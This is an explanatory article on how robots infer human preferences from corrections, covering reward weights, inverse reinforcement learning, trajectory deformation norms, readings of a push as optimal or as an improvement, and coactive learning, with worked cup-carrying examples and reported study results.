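# Learning from corrections as local improvements rather than optimal demonstrations

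## How a robot learns what a person wants, and what a correction is

Learning from corrections is a branch of robot learning in which a person changes what a robot is doing, or is about to do, and the robot uses that change to infer what the person wants. The person can make the correction by hand, through a joystick or touch screen, or in words. The wider field is reward learning, in which researchers have a machine infer its objective from what people do, because people find it hard to write down in advance everything they want from it. A correction is unusual evidence because it starts from the robot's own behaviour. Somebody who pushes a robot arm downwards has shown that lower is better than where the arm was, but not how low it should go.

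*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a household scene that illustrates most of the difficulty. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee to a table while a person sits nearby, and a laptop lies under the direct route. In the first of two user studies, the arm started each task with one mistake. It tilted the cup, carried it so high that it would break if dropped, or moved it over the laptop. In a practice round, the arm came too close to the person. The person could see the mistake and reach the arm.

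### Reward as a weighted sum

A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states the robot passes through, where a state records the position and velocity of every joint. A feature is some measurable aspect of a state, such as the cup's height above the table or its distance from the laptop. Adding up a feature along the whole trajectory gives its feature count, and Φ(ξ) is the list of all the counts. The weights θ are numbers, one per feature, that fix how much each feature matters to the person and in which direction. The reward of a trajectory is then

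R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ),

that is, each count times its weight, summed. The robot's designer supplies the features. The person has the true θ in mind, and the robot has only an estimate of it, θ̂.

A planner uses the estimate θ̂ to find the trajectory with the highest estimated reward, ξ_r = arg max θ̂ · Φ(ξ), and the arm follows it. A real planner searches a continuum of trajectories, but three are enough to show how the weights affect the choice. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the cup can take a high, middle or low path, lower paths are longer, and the weight on length is fixed at −1.

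| Path | Height count | Length count | Reward if height weight is 0 | Reward if −2 | Reward if −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 10 | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| Middle | 3 | 12 | −12 | −18 | −24 |
| Low | 2 | 15 | −15 | −19 | −23 |

The planner picks the high path when height has no weight, because that path is shortest. It picks the middle path at a weight of −2 and the low path at −4. Any weight between −1 and −3 produces the middle path, so a fairly rough estimate of the weight can still produce the right behaviour.

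Regret measures how much reward a robot loses by acting on a wrong estimate of the person's weights. It is the reward of the best trajectory minus the reward of the one the robot chose, both calculated with the true weights. If the true height weight is −2, the high path has a regret of 2 and the low path a regret of 1. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) average regret over a series of choices. The robot cannot calculate its regret because it never observes the true weights, but experimenters can if they set those weights themselves.

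### Inferring the weights from demonstrations

The older way to find θ, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to have the person demonstrate the whole task, then look for weights that would make that behaviour the best available. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. In the table, a demonstration of the middle path shows only that the height weight lies between −1 and −3. Setting every weight to zero fits any demonstration, because all paths then tie for best.

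Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, despite this ambiguity, a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

People's mistakes are a different problem. If the person's height weight is −2 but their hand sinks and they demonstrate the low path, a robot that takes the demonstration as perfect must conclude that the weight is −3 or beyond. With several inconsistent demonstrations there may be no sensible weights that make all of them optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the perfect demonstrator with a noisy one. Their model gives each trajectory the probability

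P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ · Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(θ · Φ(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over all the trajectories the person could have shown. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. At a height weight of −2 this person demonstrates the middle path about 67% of the time, the low path 24% and the high path 9%. A single low demonstration then becomes a plausible slip, and the robot need not revise its whole picture of the person to account for it.

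Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the average feature counts in the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with maximum entropy, which favors no path more than those counts require, and this choice gives the model its exponential form. They tested the model on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a prediction based on travel time alone. The gain is modest, and it was measured on taxi drivers, who have much more expertise in driving than most people have in using robot arms.

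*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) adds a coefficient β that multiplies the reward inside the exponential. A very large β describes a person who always picks the best option, and β = 0 describes one who picks at random. The paper also derives the same formula by assuming instead that people settle for an option whose reward is, on average, within some margin of the best.

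### Three kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues apply this formula to many kinds of feedback besides demonstrations. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice, and to interpret it the robot needs to know what else the person could have chosen.

Someone who gives a demonstration chooses, at least in principle, from every possible trajectory. In a pairwise comparison, the robot shows two trajectories and the person picks one. In the cup example, if the person demonstrates the middle path, the noisy model makes that choice most probable at a height weight of about −1.9. Much weaker or much stronger weights fit the choice worse, because the person passed over both the high path and the low one. If the person instead picks the middle path over the high path in a comparison, the probability of that answer keeps rising as the weight grows more negative, so the answer is evidence that height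 matters but sets no upper limit on how much.

A person giving a correction changes part of the plan ξ_r that the robot is already following, often at a single moment, rather than creating a trajectory from scratch or choosing between two finished options. Jeon and colleagues treat the correction as a choice among all the pushes the person could have given at that moment. To evaluate the reward of each push, the robot must first turn it into a complete trajectory by filling in the part the person didn't touch.

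A small grid world illustrates the result. In it, a robot has to reach a goal without crossing or dirtying a rug. A demonstration is evidence about both the rug and the goal, while a correction is evidence only about the rug, because every corrected path ends at the goal anyway. A correction may therefore give no evidence about what the robot was already getting right.

The weak point of this scheme is the set of alternatives. In a comparison the robot knows exactly what the person saw, but in a demonstration or a correction the designer has to guess what the person considered, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse. For corrections they also allow a narrower reading, in which the only alternatives are the old trajectory, ξ_r, and the new one the person is taken to intend, ξ_h. Under this reading, the push means that R(ξ_h) ≥ R(ξ_r).

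### Why whole demonstrations are hard to give

Much of the reason for using corrections, even if demonstrations carry more information, is that many robot arms are mechanically hard to guide through a full demonstration. A hand in space has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, but many robot arms have seven joints, so the elbow can swing while a cup in the hand stays still. A person who cares only about the cup must still supply what Jain, Sharma and colleagues describe as the full configuration of the arm at each time step, consistently in space and time. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, an earlier paper from the same group (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013), called optimal demonstrations on such arms "challenging and non-intuitive" to provide.

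A participant in *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023) reported "struggling a little bit with how far the robot can go", and those who had difficulty tended to look rapidly back and forth between the arm's joints and the object.

Later evidence is more favorable to hand-guiding. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach three tasks by moving the arm directly, by joystick and by hand gestures. All eight found direct guidance the easiest, and it was the fastest. When the robot replayed the hand-guided motions, it succeeded 88% of the time at picking up a peg, 83% at touching a point with a probe and 58% at wrapping a cable. Vanc and colleagues observe that users can steer an arm into a configuration that completes the immediate movement but suits the next one badly, which is the problem Jain's group described. Most of the failures,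 though, were things like slipped grasps and imprecise alignment, so the 58% doesn't show how often awkward arm configurations cause failure. With only eight users, the success rates are also rough estimates.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. According to *DexDirect* (2026), some laboratories have the operator move a duplicate arm that the robot copies, which nearly doubles the hardware. Others have the operator move the robot itself, but the operator's hands block the camera's view of the contact, so someone must rerun each motion or repair the images.

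A correction requires much less from the person than a demonstration. The robot proposes a complete trajectory, including how its elbow moves, and the person fixes the part they dislike. In the 2016 system of Jain and colleagues, the person could physically move one waypoint of the plan, drag it on a screen, or pick a better trajectory from a ranked list. They compare this to web search, where few people could name the best pages for a query but anyone can click on a result that is better than the top one.

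### A push as disturbance, a push as information

For most of the history of physical contact between people and robots, a push taught the robot nothing. The standard method is impedance control, which goes back to Hogan, in *Impedance Control* (1985). Hogan argued that a robot arm in contact with something is part of a coupled system, and that controlling its position alone, or its force alone, is inadequate. The controller should govern the relation between the two. In the simple version that Losey and colleagues use, the command to the motors is

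u_r = K(q_r − q) + B(q̇_r − q̇),

where q is the arm's actual configuration, q_r is the one the plan prescribes for that moment, the dotted terms are the corresponding velocities, and K and B set stiffness and damping. The arm behaves as if a damped spring tied it to its plan. Push it and it yields; let go and the spring pulls it back. Nothing in the equation alters the plan itself. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) describes what this means for a robot that is about to spill a drink: a person can grab the arm and stop it, but on release the robot carries on spilling.

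Holding such an arm off its planned path can take a lot of force. In an experiment in *A Null Space Compliance Approach for Maintaining Safety and Tracking Performance* (2025), a user tried to hold the tool in place under classical impedance control. The force needed rose to 60 newtons, roughly the weight of six litres of water, and the user held on for only about three seconds.

Yielding to a push is still valuable, and *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) describes impedance control as the layer that lets humanoid arms give way to unexpected human forces. But some engineers would like the arm to yield less. In tests in *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026), steady pushes of 5 and 25 newtons moved a conventionally controlled arm 27 and 73 millimetres off course, while the paper's own controller cancelled the push and held the error to about 0.03 millimetres. That is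 an improvement if the plan is right, but if the plan takes the coffee over the laptop, a person pushing the arm with 25 newtons can no longer push it off that path.

Around 2017 a few researchers began to question the assumption that the robot's plan is right. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, pointed out that under impedance control a person can push the arm away from its planned path without changing the plan. They designed a method in which the push also bends the rest of the path. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, went further and let the push change the robot's objective. They reasoned that the robot's trajectory is the best one under its current objective weights, so if a person intervenes, the weights are probably wrong. Changing the weights also affects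 behavior beyond the current path, so a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will stay close to the next one too. Later work such as *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still cites the paper.

Let P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) be the probability that the person applies the push u_h, given the robot's state x, its own action u_r and the person's weights θ. A robot that treats pushes as disturbances assumes this probability is the same for every θ, so under Bayes' rule its beliefs about θ don't change, however often the person pushes. Losey and colleagues instead assume that a push is exponentially more likely the more reward it leads to under θ, which is the noisy-optimal model applied to pushes. A downward push is then more likely from a person who wants the cup low, so it is evidence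 that the person wants the cup low.

Years earlier, Jain's group had used corrections as evidence to improve the robot's next attempt. The goal of the 2017 work was to improve the current attempt, while the robot was still holding the cup.

Losey and colleagues compared the two treatments with ten participants and a seven-joint arm, on the tilted cup, the high cup and the laptop tasks. When the robot learned from pushes, participants used significantly less force and spent less time correcting it, and the robot did the tasks better. Participants rated how well the robot understood what they wanted, giving the learning robot 5.1 out of 7 and the impedance-controlled one 1.7. They did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one remarked that after a hard enough push it seemed "to fall into another mode".

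The experiment favoured learning in one respect, because almost every push was a deliberate correction. The robot's objective was wrong in every task, and the experimenters showed participants the desired motion beforehand and told them to correct the robot towards it. A robot that treats all contact as information would also learn from accidental bumps.

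## What a push says: better than before, not best

A push moves the arm at one point, but the reward θ·Φ(ξ) is defined over a whole trajectory. Before a robot can use the push to revise its weights θ, its designer has to specify how it infers the complete trajectory the person intended and what that trajectory implies about θ. Designers have made different choices, so after someone pushes a cup down by 15 cm, one robot will carry it at exactly the new height, another will carry it lower still, and a third will infer only that the old height was too high.

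### From one point to a whole trajectory

Suppose the plan has a fixed start, a fixed end and five waypoints in between, and the person moves the middle waypoint by 6 cm. The robot knows where the middle waypoint should go and has no direct evidence about the other four. Zhang and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, have the robot make the smallest change to its plan that agrees with the correction:

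minimise ½‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²_A, where ξ_h passes through the corrected point and keeps the start and end of ξ_r.

The answer depends on how one measures "smallest". The matrix A defines the measure, called a norm, and the squared size of a change v is vᵀAv. Under the Euclidean norm, A is the identity matrix and the squared size is the sum of the squared shifts. Moving any other waypoint only adds to that sum, so the other four stay where they were. Under the velocity norm, A has 2s on its diagonal and −1s beside them, and the squared size is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring shifts. A sudden jump between neighbours adds a lot to this sum, so the smallest change climbs to 6 cm in equal steps and comes down again.

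| Intended trajectory | Shifts of the five waypoints (cm) | Squared size, Euclidean | Squared size, velocity | Total shift (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 | 36 | 72 | 6 |
| Velocity norm | 2, 4, 6, 4, 2 | 76 | 24 | 18 |

The general solution multiplies the correction by the inverse matrix A⁻¹, which spreads it along the trajectory. If the person had moved the second waypoint instead of the middle one, the velocity norm would give shifts of 3, 6, 4.5, 3 and 1.5 cm. The shifts shrink more slowly toward the farther fixed end because they are spread over more waypoints. Zhang and Dragan also try a bell-shaped spread whose width the designer can tune. With a width of one waypoint, it gives shifts of about 0.8, 3.6, 6, 3.6 and 0.8 cm for a push on the middle waypoint.

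Jain and colleagues used the older, single-waypoint version for a robot that had planned to carry a knife too close to some flowers. The person moved one waypoint aside, and the rest of the plan stayed the same. That assumption is reasonable for their planner, which produced trajectories with a few widely spaced waypoints. Zhang and Dragan object that many planners now produce smooth trajectories with many closely spaced waypoints. Moving only one of them makes the arm jerk out to the corrected point and back, which the person probably didn't intend.

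The trajectory the robot produces from a push might not even be an improvement on the original. Suppose the five waypoints are level, the person wants the cup 6 cm lower at all of them, and the reward subtracts the squared height error at each waypoint plus c times the squared differences between neighbouring heights. The Euclidean trajectory gains 36 on height and loses 72c on smoothness, so if c is above 0.5, the person likes it less than the original, even though the push was helpful. The velocity-norm trajectory gains 140 on height and loses 24c on smoothness, so it is an improvement as long as c is below about 5.8.

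This line of work took the idea of spreading a push along the plan from Losey and O'Malley's path-bending method. Their norm penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because people's own reaching movements keep jerk low. The push alters only a future stretch of fixed duration, after which the robot rejoins its original plan. The altered stretch must match the original path's position and velocity at both ends, or the person would feel a jolt through the arm. The robot calculates the bend as if the person will keep pushing with the same force for the whole stretch. That is a crude forecast, but Losey and O'Malley cite earlier experiments in which simple forecasts of human input worked better than complicated ones.

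Losey and colleagues borrow the idea for reward learning, usually with the velocity norm, and start from the force on the arm rather than a corrected position:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μA⁻¹U_h.

Here U_h is the person's push at the current moment and zero at all other moments, and μ, which the designer picks, sets how far a given force bends the trajectory. If μ doubles, the same push produces an intended trajectory twice as far from the plan, so the "intended" height of the cup is partly the designer's choice. This matters a good deal if the robot then treats that height as the person's ideal.

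### Which norm matches what people mean

The norm also determines how strong the evidence appears. In the table, the total shift is three times as large under the velocity norm, so a feature that sums height along the path changes three times as much after the same push. Zhang and Dragan found that wider spreading changed the weights more sharply and needed a smaller learning rate, so they tuned the rate separately for each norm before comparing them.

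The simulations placed an arm among objects that it should approach or avoid, with randomly chosen true weights. There were 25 environments for each combination of the number of object types and the number of objects per type. The simulated person found the waypoint where the robot's plan differed most from the best trajectory and moved it to the corresponding position on that trajectory. Wider spreading led to better plans in simple environments, but narrower spreading became more effective as clutter increased. The velocity norm did somewhat better than the Euclidean norm overall, except in environments with both a lot of clutter and many object types.

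In a cluttered scene, a correction can mislead the robot because a waypoint that the person never touched may be close to another object. Suppose the person moves the middle waypoint 6 cm away from a laptop, and a vase stands beside the fourth waypoint, on the side the path is moving towards. Under the velocity norm, the fourth waypoint moves 4 cm closer to the vase. The robot finds that the intended trajectory is closer to the vase than the original one and infers that the person prefers this. Under the Euclidean norm, the fourth waypoint does not move, and the robot learns only about the laptop.

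These simulations make the robot's task easier in one way, because the simulated person always moves the corrected waypoint exactly to its place on the best trajectory. They therefore don't show which norm works better when a person pushes too far or not far enough.

Zhang and Dragan then ran a study with 26 Berkeley students, who taught a seven-joint arm to carry a cup close to the table, over the table and away from a laptop. Participants named a waypoint aloud and moved the arm by hand while its motors cancelled its weight. Everyone used both norms, with up to five corrections for each. Each person worked in one of two environments, one chosen because it might benefit from spreading corrections widely and the other because it might need more local corrections.

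The velocity norm produced better plans than the Euclidean norm, judged by the true weights (F(1, 277) = 48.3, p < 0.0001, where F compares the effect of the norm with the unexplained variation). The advantage was clear in one environment and only marginally significant in the other, so the Euclidean norm did not do better in either, even though the researchers had tried to include an environment that might favour it. Participants also reported that the velocity norm's corrected trajectories were closer to what they had in mind (F(1, 22) = 37.1, p < 0.0001), and found it easier to anticipate how the robot would respond. Ratings of how easy the arm was to handle physically did not differ, as expected, since the handling was identical under both norms.

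Some participants chose freely where to correct, while others were told to correct the point of largest error. Those who chose freely got slightly better plans (p = 0.041), although they rated the corrected trajectories lower. People seem to be decent judges of where to push, or at least no worse than the rule of correcting the largest error.

I take this as good evidence against moving one waypoint in isolation, but much weaker evidence for the velocity norm. The study compared only two norms, and the researchers showed participants the best trajectory and asked them to reproduce it, so participants weren't expressing their own preferences. Zhang and Dragan acknowledge this, and say the method's biggest limitation is that the robot must commit to one norm in advance.

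### Three readings of the same push

Once the robot has the person's intended trajectory, it must interpret their choice. There are three common readings. Under the optimal reading, the person chose the best possible trajectory. Under the improvement reading, they chose one better than the robot's plan. Under what one could call the penalised reading, they chose the trajectory that scores best after subtracting a penalty for moving far from the plan, with a number λ setting the size of the penalty.

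| Reading | What it assumes, without noise | Probability of ξ_h, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | θ·Φ(ξ_h) ≥ θ·Φ(ξ) for every ξ | exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h)) / Σ exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) |
| Improvement | θ·Φ(ξ_h) > θ·Φ(ξ_r) | exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h)) / [exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h)) + exp(θ·Φ(ξ_r))] |
| Penalised | ξ_h maximises θ·Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖² | exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²) / Σ exp(θ·Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_r‖²) |

The sums run over all the trajectories the person could have chosen.

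The robot carries a cup 60 cm above the table, and the person pushes it down to 45 cm. Suppose the reward for carrying the cup at height h is −(h − h*)², where h* is the height the person prefers. This expands to 2h*·h − h² − (h*)², and the last term is a constant that doesn't affect any choice. The reward is therefore still a weighted sum of features, h and h². The weight on h² is −1, so the only unknown weight is 2h*.

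Under the optimal reading, no height beats 45 cm, and the reward is highest at h*, so h* = 45.

Under the improvement reading, 45 cm beats 60 cm:

−(45 − h*)² > −(60 − h*)².

This is true whenever h* is closer to 45 than to 60, which means h* < 52.5. The robot has an upper limit on the preferred height but no estimate of it.

Under the penalised reading, the person chose the h that maximises −(h − h*)² − λ(h − 60)². Setting the derivative to zero gives h − h* = λ(60 − h), and putting in h = 45 gives h* = 45 − 15λ. If λ is 0, this is the optimal reading again. If λ is 1, the person prefers 30 cm and stopped halfway because moving the cup further wasn't worth the effort. The robot cannot infer λ from a single push, because any preferred height from 45 cm down to the table is consistent with some λ between 0 and 3. Its conclusion therefore depends entirely on which λ the designer assumed.

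Now suppose that the person actually wants the cup at 50 cm, and their hand goes too far. Their reward was −100 at 60 cm and is −25 at 45 cm. The push overshot by 5 cm and is still a large improvement. This table compares the readings for that person and for two others who all made the same push:

| Reading | Inferred height (cm) | Prefers 40: stopped short | Prefers 50: overshot a little | Prefers 55: overshot a lot |
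|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 45 | 5 too high | 5 too low | 10 too low |
| Improvement | below 52.5 | correct | correct | wrong |
| Penalised, λ = 1/3 | 40 | exact | 10 too low | 15 too low |

The penalised reading is exact when somebody stops short by the expected amount. It does worst when somebody overshoots, because the robot assumes they wanted to go further still. The improvement reading can also fail when somebody overshoots. Somebody who prefers 55 cm needed to move the cup by 5 cm but moved it by 15 cm, which left it further from their ideal than it started. In this example, the improvement reading fails once a push in the right direction goes at least twice as far as it should.

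The two readings still differ when noise is added. If the reward is multiplied by 0.01 to keep the numbers readable, the optimal reading gives a bell curve of plausible preferred heights centred on 45 cm. Preferences for 30 cm and 60 cm are then equally likely, since both are 15 cm away, even though somebody who prefers 60 cm already had the cup where they wanted it. Under the improvement reading, a person who prefers 60 cm would choose 45 cm over 60 cm about 10% of the time, and one who prefers 30 cm would do so more than 99% of the time.

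Noise models for demonstrations usually scatter errors around the best behaviour, but Jain and colleagues point out that people's relative preferences are biased and can be far from optimal. A person who nudges the cup only part of the way to the height they want errs in the same direction each time, so averaging the nudges as if they were noisy demonstrations won't recover that height.

### A half-space of weights

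Under the improvement reading, a push implies θ·ΔΦ > 0, where ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r) is the change in feature counts. With several features, each possible set of weights θ is a point in space, and the weights for which θ·ΔΦ = 0 form a flat boundary through the origin. The push leaves only the weights on one side of this boundary, a region called a half-space.

In the earlier example, a push from the high path to the middle one lowers the height count from 5 to 3 and raises the length count from 10 to 12, so ΔΦ = (−2, 2). The push implies that the height weight is below the length weight, which is fixed at −1. Treating the middle path as optimal would add the lower limit of −3 that a demonstration of that path gives. That limit is useful if the person considered the low path, but unfounded if they only wanted to lower the cup a bit.

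One half-space leaves many sets of weights possible, and some later methods combine the half-spaces from successive corrections. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. They began with 1,371 candidate sets of weights and a hand-written reward that worked in two training environments. Many candidates agreed with that reward in training but behaved badly in two new environments. Improving one inefficient trajectory that stayed too close to the table ruled out candidates that sacrificed too much efficiency to stay near it. This correction was not enough on its own, but after one further comparison, every remaining candidate behaved correctly in all four environments. The researchers worked with weights they already knew, so the case study shows how feedback can combine but not how many corrections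 an ordinary user would need.

### How the penalty disappears in practice

The readings overlap more in working systems than in the table. Losey and colleagues start with the penalised reading, reasoning that a person wants the task done well but would rather not push very hard. But its denominator covers every trajectory the person could have intended, so a robot cannot calculate it while somebody is holding its arm.

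So they approximate the denominator by looking only at trajectories around the robot's current plan, ξ_r. This is Laplace's method, which replaces a difficult integral with one over a bell curve. It leaves

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ≈ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − θ·Φ(ξ_r) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²).

The last term doesn't contain θ, so it doesn't affect which weights fit best, and λ drops out of the learning rule. This leaves the difference in reward between the new trajectory and the old one. Losey and colleagues explicitly assume that the new trajectory is an improvement.

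For the cup, the logarithm of this expression is 30(52.5 − h*), minus a constant. It keeps rising as h* falls, so it has no peak at 45 − 15λ or anywhere else. Used alone, it would lower the estimate without limit, but the robot also penalises moving far from its previous estimate, which prevents this. In this example, the approximation is accurate when λ is large but poor when λ is close to zero, because the exact calculation then has a clear peak near 45 cm that the approximation omits. Leaving it out seems sensible, given how little a designer knows about λ.

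One cannot tell from a method's update rule alone whether it treats a corrected trajectory as the best one or only as better than before, because both readings can produce the same small step. According to Jeon and colleagues, the algorithm from Jain's group can be seen as treating the improved trajectory as a demonstration and then taking one small step towards the weights that would explain it.

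### The alternatives decide the reading

Jeon and colleagues model feedback as a noisy choice, and the readings differ in how they set up that choice. In the optimal reading, the person chooses ξ_h from all possible trajectories. In the improvement reading, the person follows the same rule but chooses only between ξ_h and ξ_r. The penalised reading keeps the full set of trajectories and assigns a penalty to each one.

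Jeon and colleagues' own set of options for a correction contains all the pushes available at that moment, and they use the deformation with A⁻¹ to complete each push into a trajectory. This gives yet another result, in which the chosen push has to be the best one available but need not lead to the best trajectory.

Suppose the robot plans to carry the cup at 60 cm at all five inner waypoints, the person wants the same height h* at all of them, and the reward penalizes the sum of the squared height errors. The person pushes the middle waypoint down to 45 cm. Under the velocity norm, the five waypoints drop by 5, 10, 15, 10 and 5 cm. Pushing the middle waypoint exactly to h* would leave the other four too high, so the best single push moves it about 1.42 times the distance from 60 cm to h*. If the person's push was the best available, h* is about 49.4 cm. If the person was choosing only between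 the old and new trajectories, h* is below 54.7 cm. Under the Euclidean norm, the push moves only the middle waypoint, so the best push takes it exactly to h*. If the person's push was the best available under that norm, h* is 45 cm.

So overshooting at the point of contact can be skilful, but only if the person knows how the robot will spread the push, and I doubt that many people do.

Assuming the wrong set of options can do more damage than noise. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper compared it with the cheaper packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

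They tested such mistakes in four simulated grid worlds containing a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration from a restricted set, and the robot interpreted it using a different set. The researchers then compared this robot's behaviour with that of a robot that knew the real set. In the most relevant cases, the robot's set contained a better demonstration than any the person could give. Mean regret in these cases was 0.23 when the robot's set also included everything the person could do, and 2.06 when the two sets only partly overlapped, with the worst of the 24 trials reaching 24.7. The median was zero for every kind of mistake, so most errors did no harm, but a few were very harmful.

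The disasters happened when the person's choice was the worst of the options the robot assumed they had, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what they wanted. The same could happen with a cup. Say the person wants the cup at a height of 20 cm but can push it down only from 60 to 45 cm before running out of reach. If the robot assumes they could have put it anywhere between 10 and 45 cm, it will conclude from their choice of the highest position that they like the cup high.

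Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers lean towards assuming a large set of options. I don't think this counts against the improvement reading, even though it assumes the smallest set possible. A large set is meant to avoid leaving out things the person could have done. With only two options, if the person could have had either and chose the better one, their true weights must lie in the half-space, whatever else they could or couldn't do. The optimal reading has no such guarantee, because one push can reach very few of the trajectories it assumes were available. How much error this causes with real pushes is unknown, since Freedman and colleagues tested demonstrations, mostly with randomly generated sets of options.

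Reading a push as an improvement still depends on a guess. The person saw at least part of the robot's plan but never saw ξ_h, which the robot built from a single point. If the robot spreads the push badly along the trajectory, it will compare its plan with a trajectory the person didn't ask for.

With the smaller set, each correction teaches the robot less. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* shows one way to learn more from each one. It uses 876 corrections in which people supplied the rest of the motion themselves, so the robot did not have to extrapolate. The simplest version treats each correction as one comparison and assumes that the corrected trajectory is better on average than the rest of the robot's plan. A finer version matches the two at 30 points and assumes that the corrected motion is better at every point.

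The researchers tested how well each version could locate the task's goal, measured by the divergence between the inferred and target distributions, where zero is a perfect match. With a neural network as the value function, the single comparison scored 0.703 and the 30 comparisons scored 0.073. Breaking up the correction helped much less with a plain weighted sum of features, the kind of reward used here, where the scores were 1.704 and 1.574. In the final test of six methods, the single whole-trajectory comparison had the worst average. It did worse than even a baseline that treats each step of the correction as a near-best choice among steps of the same length, although that baseline also learned from when people intervened.

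That counts against the simplest version of the improvement reading. The finer version does better by assuming more, but its assumption fails if a good correction has to pass through a worse position to reach a better one, as when a cup has to rise over a box before it can come down closer to the table. The researchers also trained the models using the true goals and never had a robot act on what it had learned, so the scores measure how well each version identifies a goal, not how well a robot would then behave.

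## Learning from improvements: the online update and its guarantee

A single comparison between the robot's plan and a better one is consistent with many possible weights. But people can correct a robot repeatedly, and coactive learning uses the whole series of corrections. The learner makes a proposal, the person answers with something a little better, and the learner adjusts its weights before proposing again. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2011), in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*, devised the algorithm for search engines and recommender systems. If a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D and the user clicks B and D, the order B, D, A, C would have been better, though it's unlikely to be the best possible.

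Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether such feedback is an improvement in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012). They used records of 16 students answering ten questions with Google, moved every page a student had clicked to the top of the list, and had human assessors judge the pages. The new order was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the order hadn't changed. The feedback stayed accurate even for students who had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order.

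Coactive learning differs from other forms of online learning in who picks the options. In a bandit problem, the learner tries one option and observes its score. In a dueling bandit problem, it picks two options and learns which is better. In coactive learning, as Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) explain in *Coactive Learning*, the learner picks one option and the person supplies the other. The learner avoids much of the search for better options because the person already has some idea of which ones are better.

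### One round of learning

For a robot arm, each round has three steps:

1. The robot proposes ξ_r, the trajectory that its current weights rate highest.
2. The person responds with an improved trajectory, ξ_h.
3. The robot updates its weights: new θ̂ = old θ̂ + η(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)).

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. A feature's weight goes up if its count is higher on the improved trajectory and down if the count is lower.

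Suppose the two features are the cup's closeness to the table and its uprightness, both weights start at zero, and η is 1. The person pushes the cup down, which raises the closeness count by 0.30. The cup also tips a little, which lowers the uprightness count by 0.10. The new weights are

(0, 0) + 1 × (0.30, −0.10) = (0.30, −0.10).

Before the push, the robot rated the two trajectories equally. It now rates the corrected one higher by 0.30 × 0.30 + (−0.10) × (−0.10) = 0.10. Every update raises the corrected trajectory's rating relative to the original's by η times the squared length of the feature difference, though one update may not be enough to put the corrected trajectory ahead.

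The robot has also learned that a tilted cup is slightly better than an upright one, which the person probably didn't mean. If they make a second correction that straightens the cup without changing its height, the difference is (0, 0.20) and the weights become (0.30, 0.10), which fixes the mistake.

When all the weights start at zero, η has no effect on the robot's behaviour, because doubling it doubles every weight and the same trajectory still scores highest. When some weights start non-zero, η determines how quickly corrections outweigh those initial values.

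Jain and colleagues applied this rule to robot arms. They used 75 features to describe the trajectory and added others for pairs of object properties, such as a liquid passing above something electronic. They tested the rule on 35 household tasks and 16 supermarket checkout tasks. On a new task, a robot that had already received feedback on similar tasks initially ranked trajectories better than an untrained one, but the two performed equally well after more feedback. Both outperformed a learner that treated all feedback as optimal.

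### Measuring how much a correction helps

If corrections could be arbitrarily small improvements, no learner could promise much. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore measure each one against the improvement that was possible. Feedback is α-informative if

R(ξ_h; θ) − R(ξ_r; θ) ≥ α[R(ξ*; θ) − R(ξ_r; θ)] − s,

where θ is the person's true weights, ξ* is the best trajectory under them, and α is above 0 and at most 1. Without the last term, the person must close at least a fraction α of the gap between the robot's proposal and the best one. The slack s covers corrections that fall short of this.

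In the cup example, the reward is −(h − h*)² and the plan puts the cup at 60 cm. If a person who prefers 40 cm pushes it to 50 cm, the reward rises from −400 to −100. That closes 300 points of a 400-point gap, so α is 0.75, even though the cup moved only half the distance. If a person who prefers 55 cm pushes the cup to 45 cm, the reward falls from −25 to −100. No positive α fits that push without slack, and at α = 0.75 the slack is 0.75 × 25 + 75 = 93.75.

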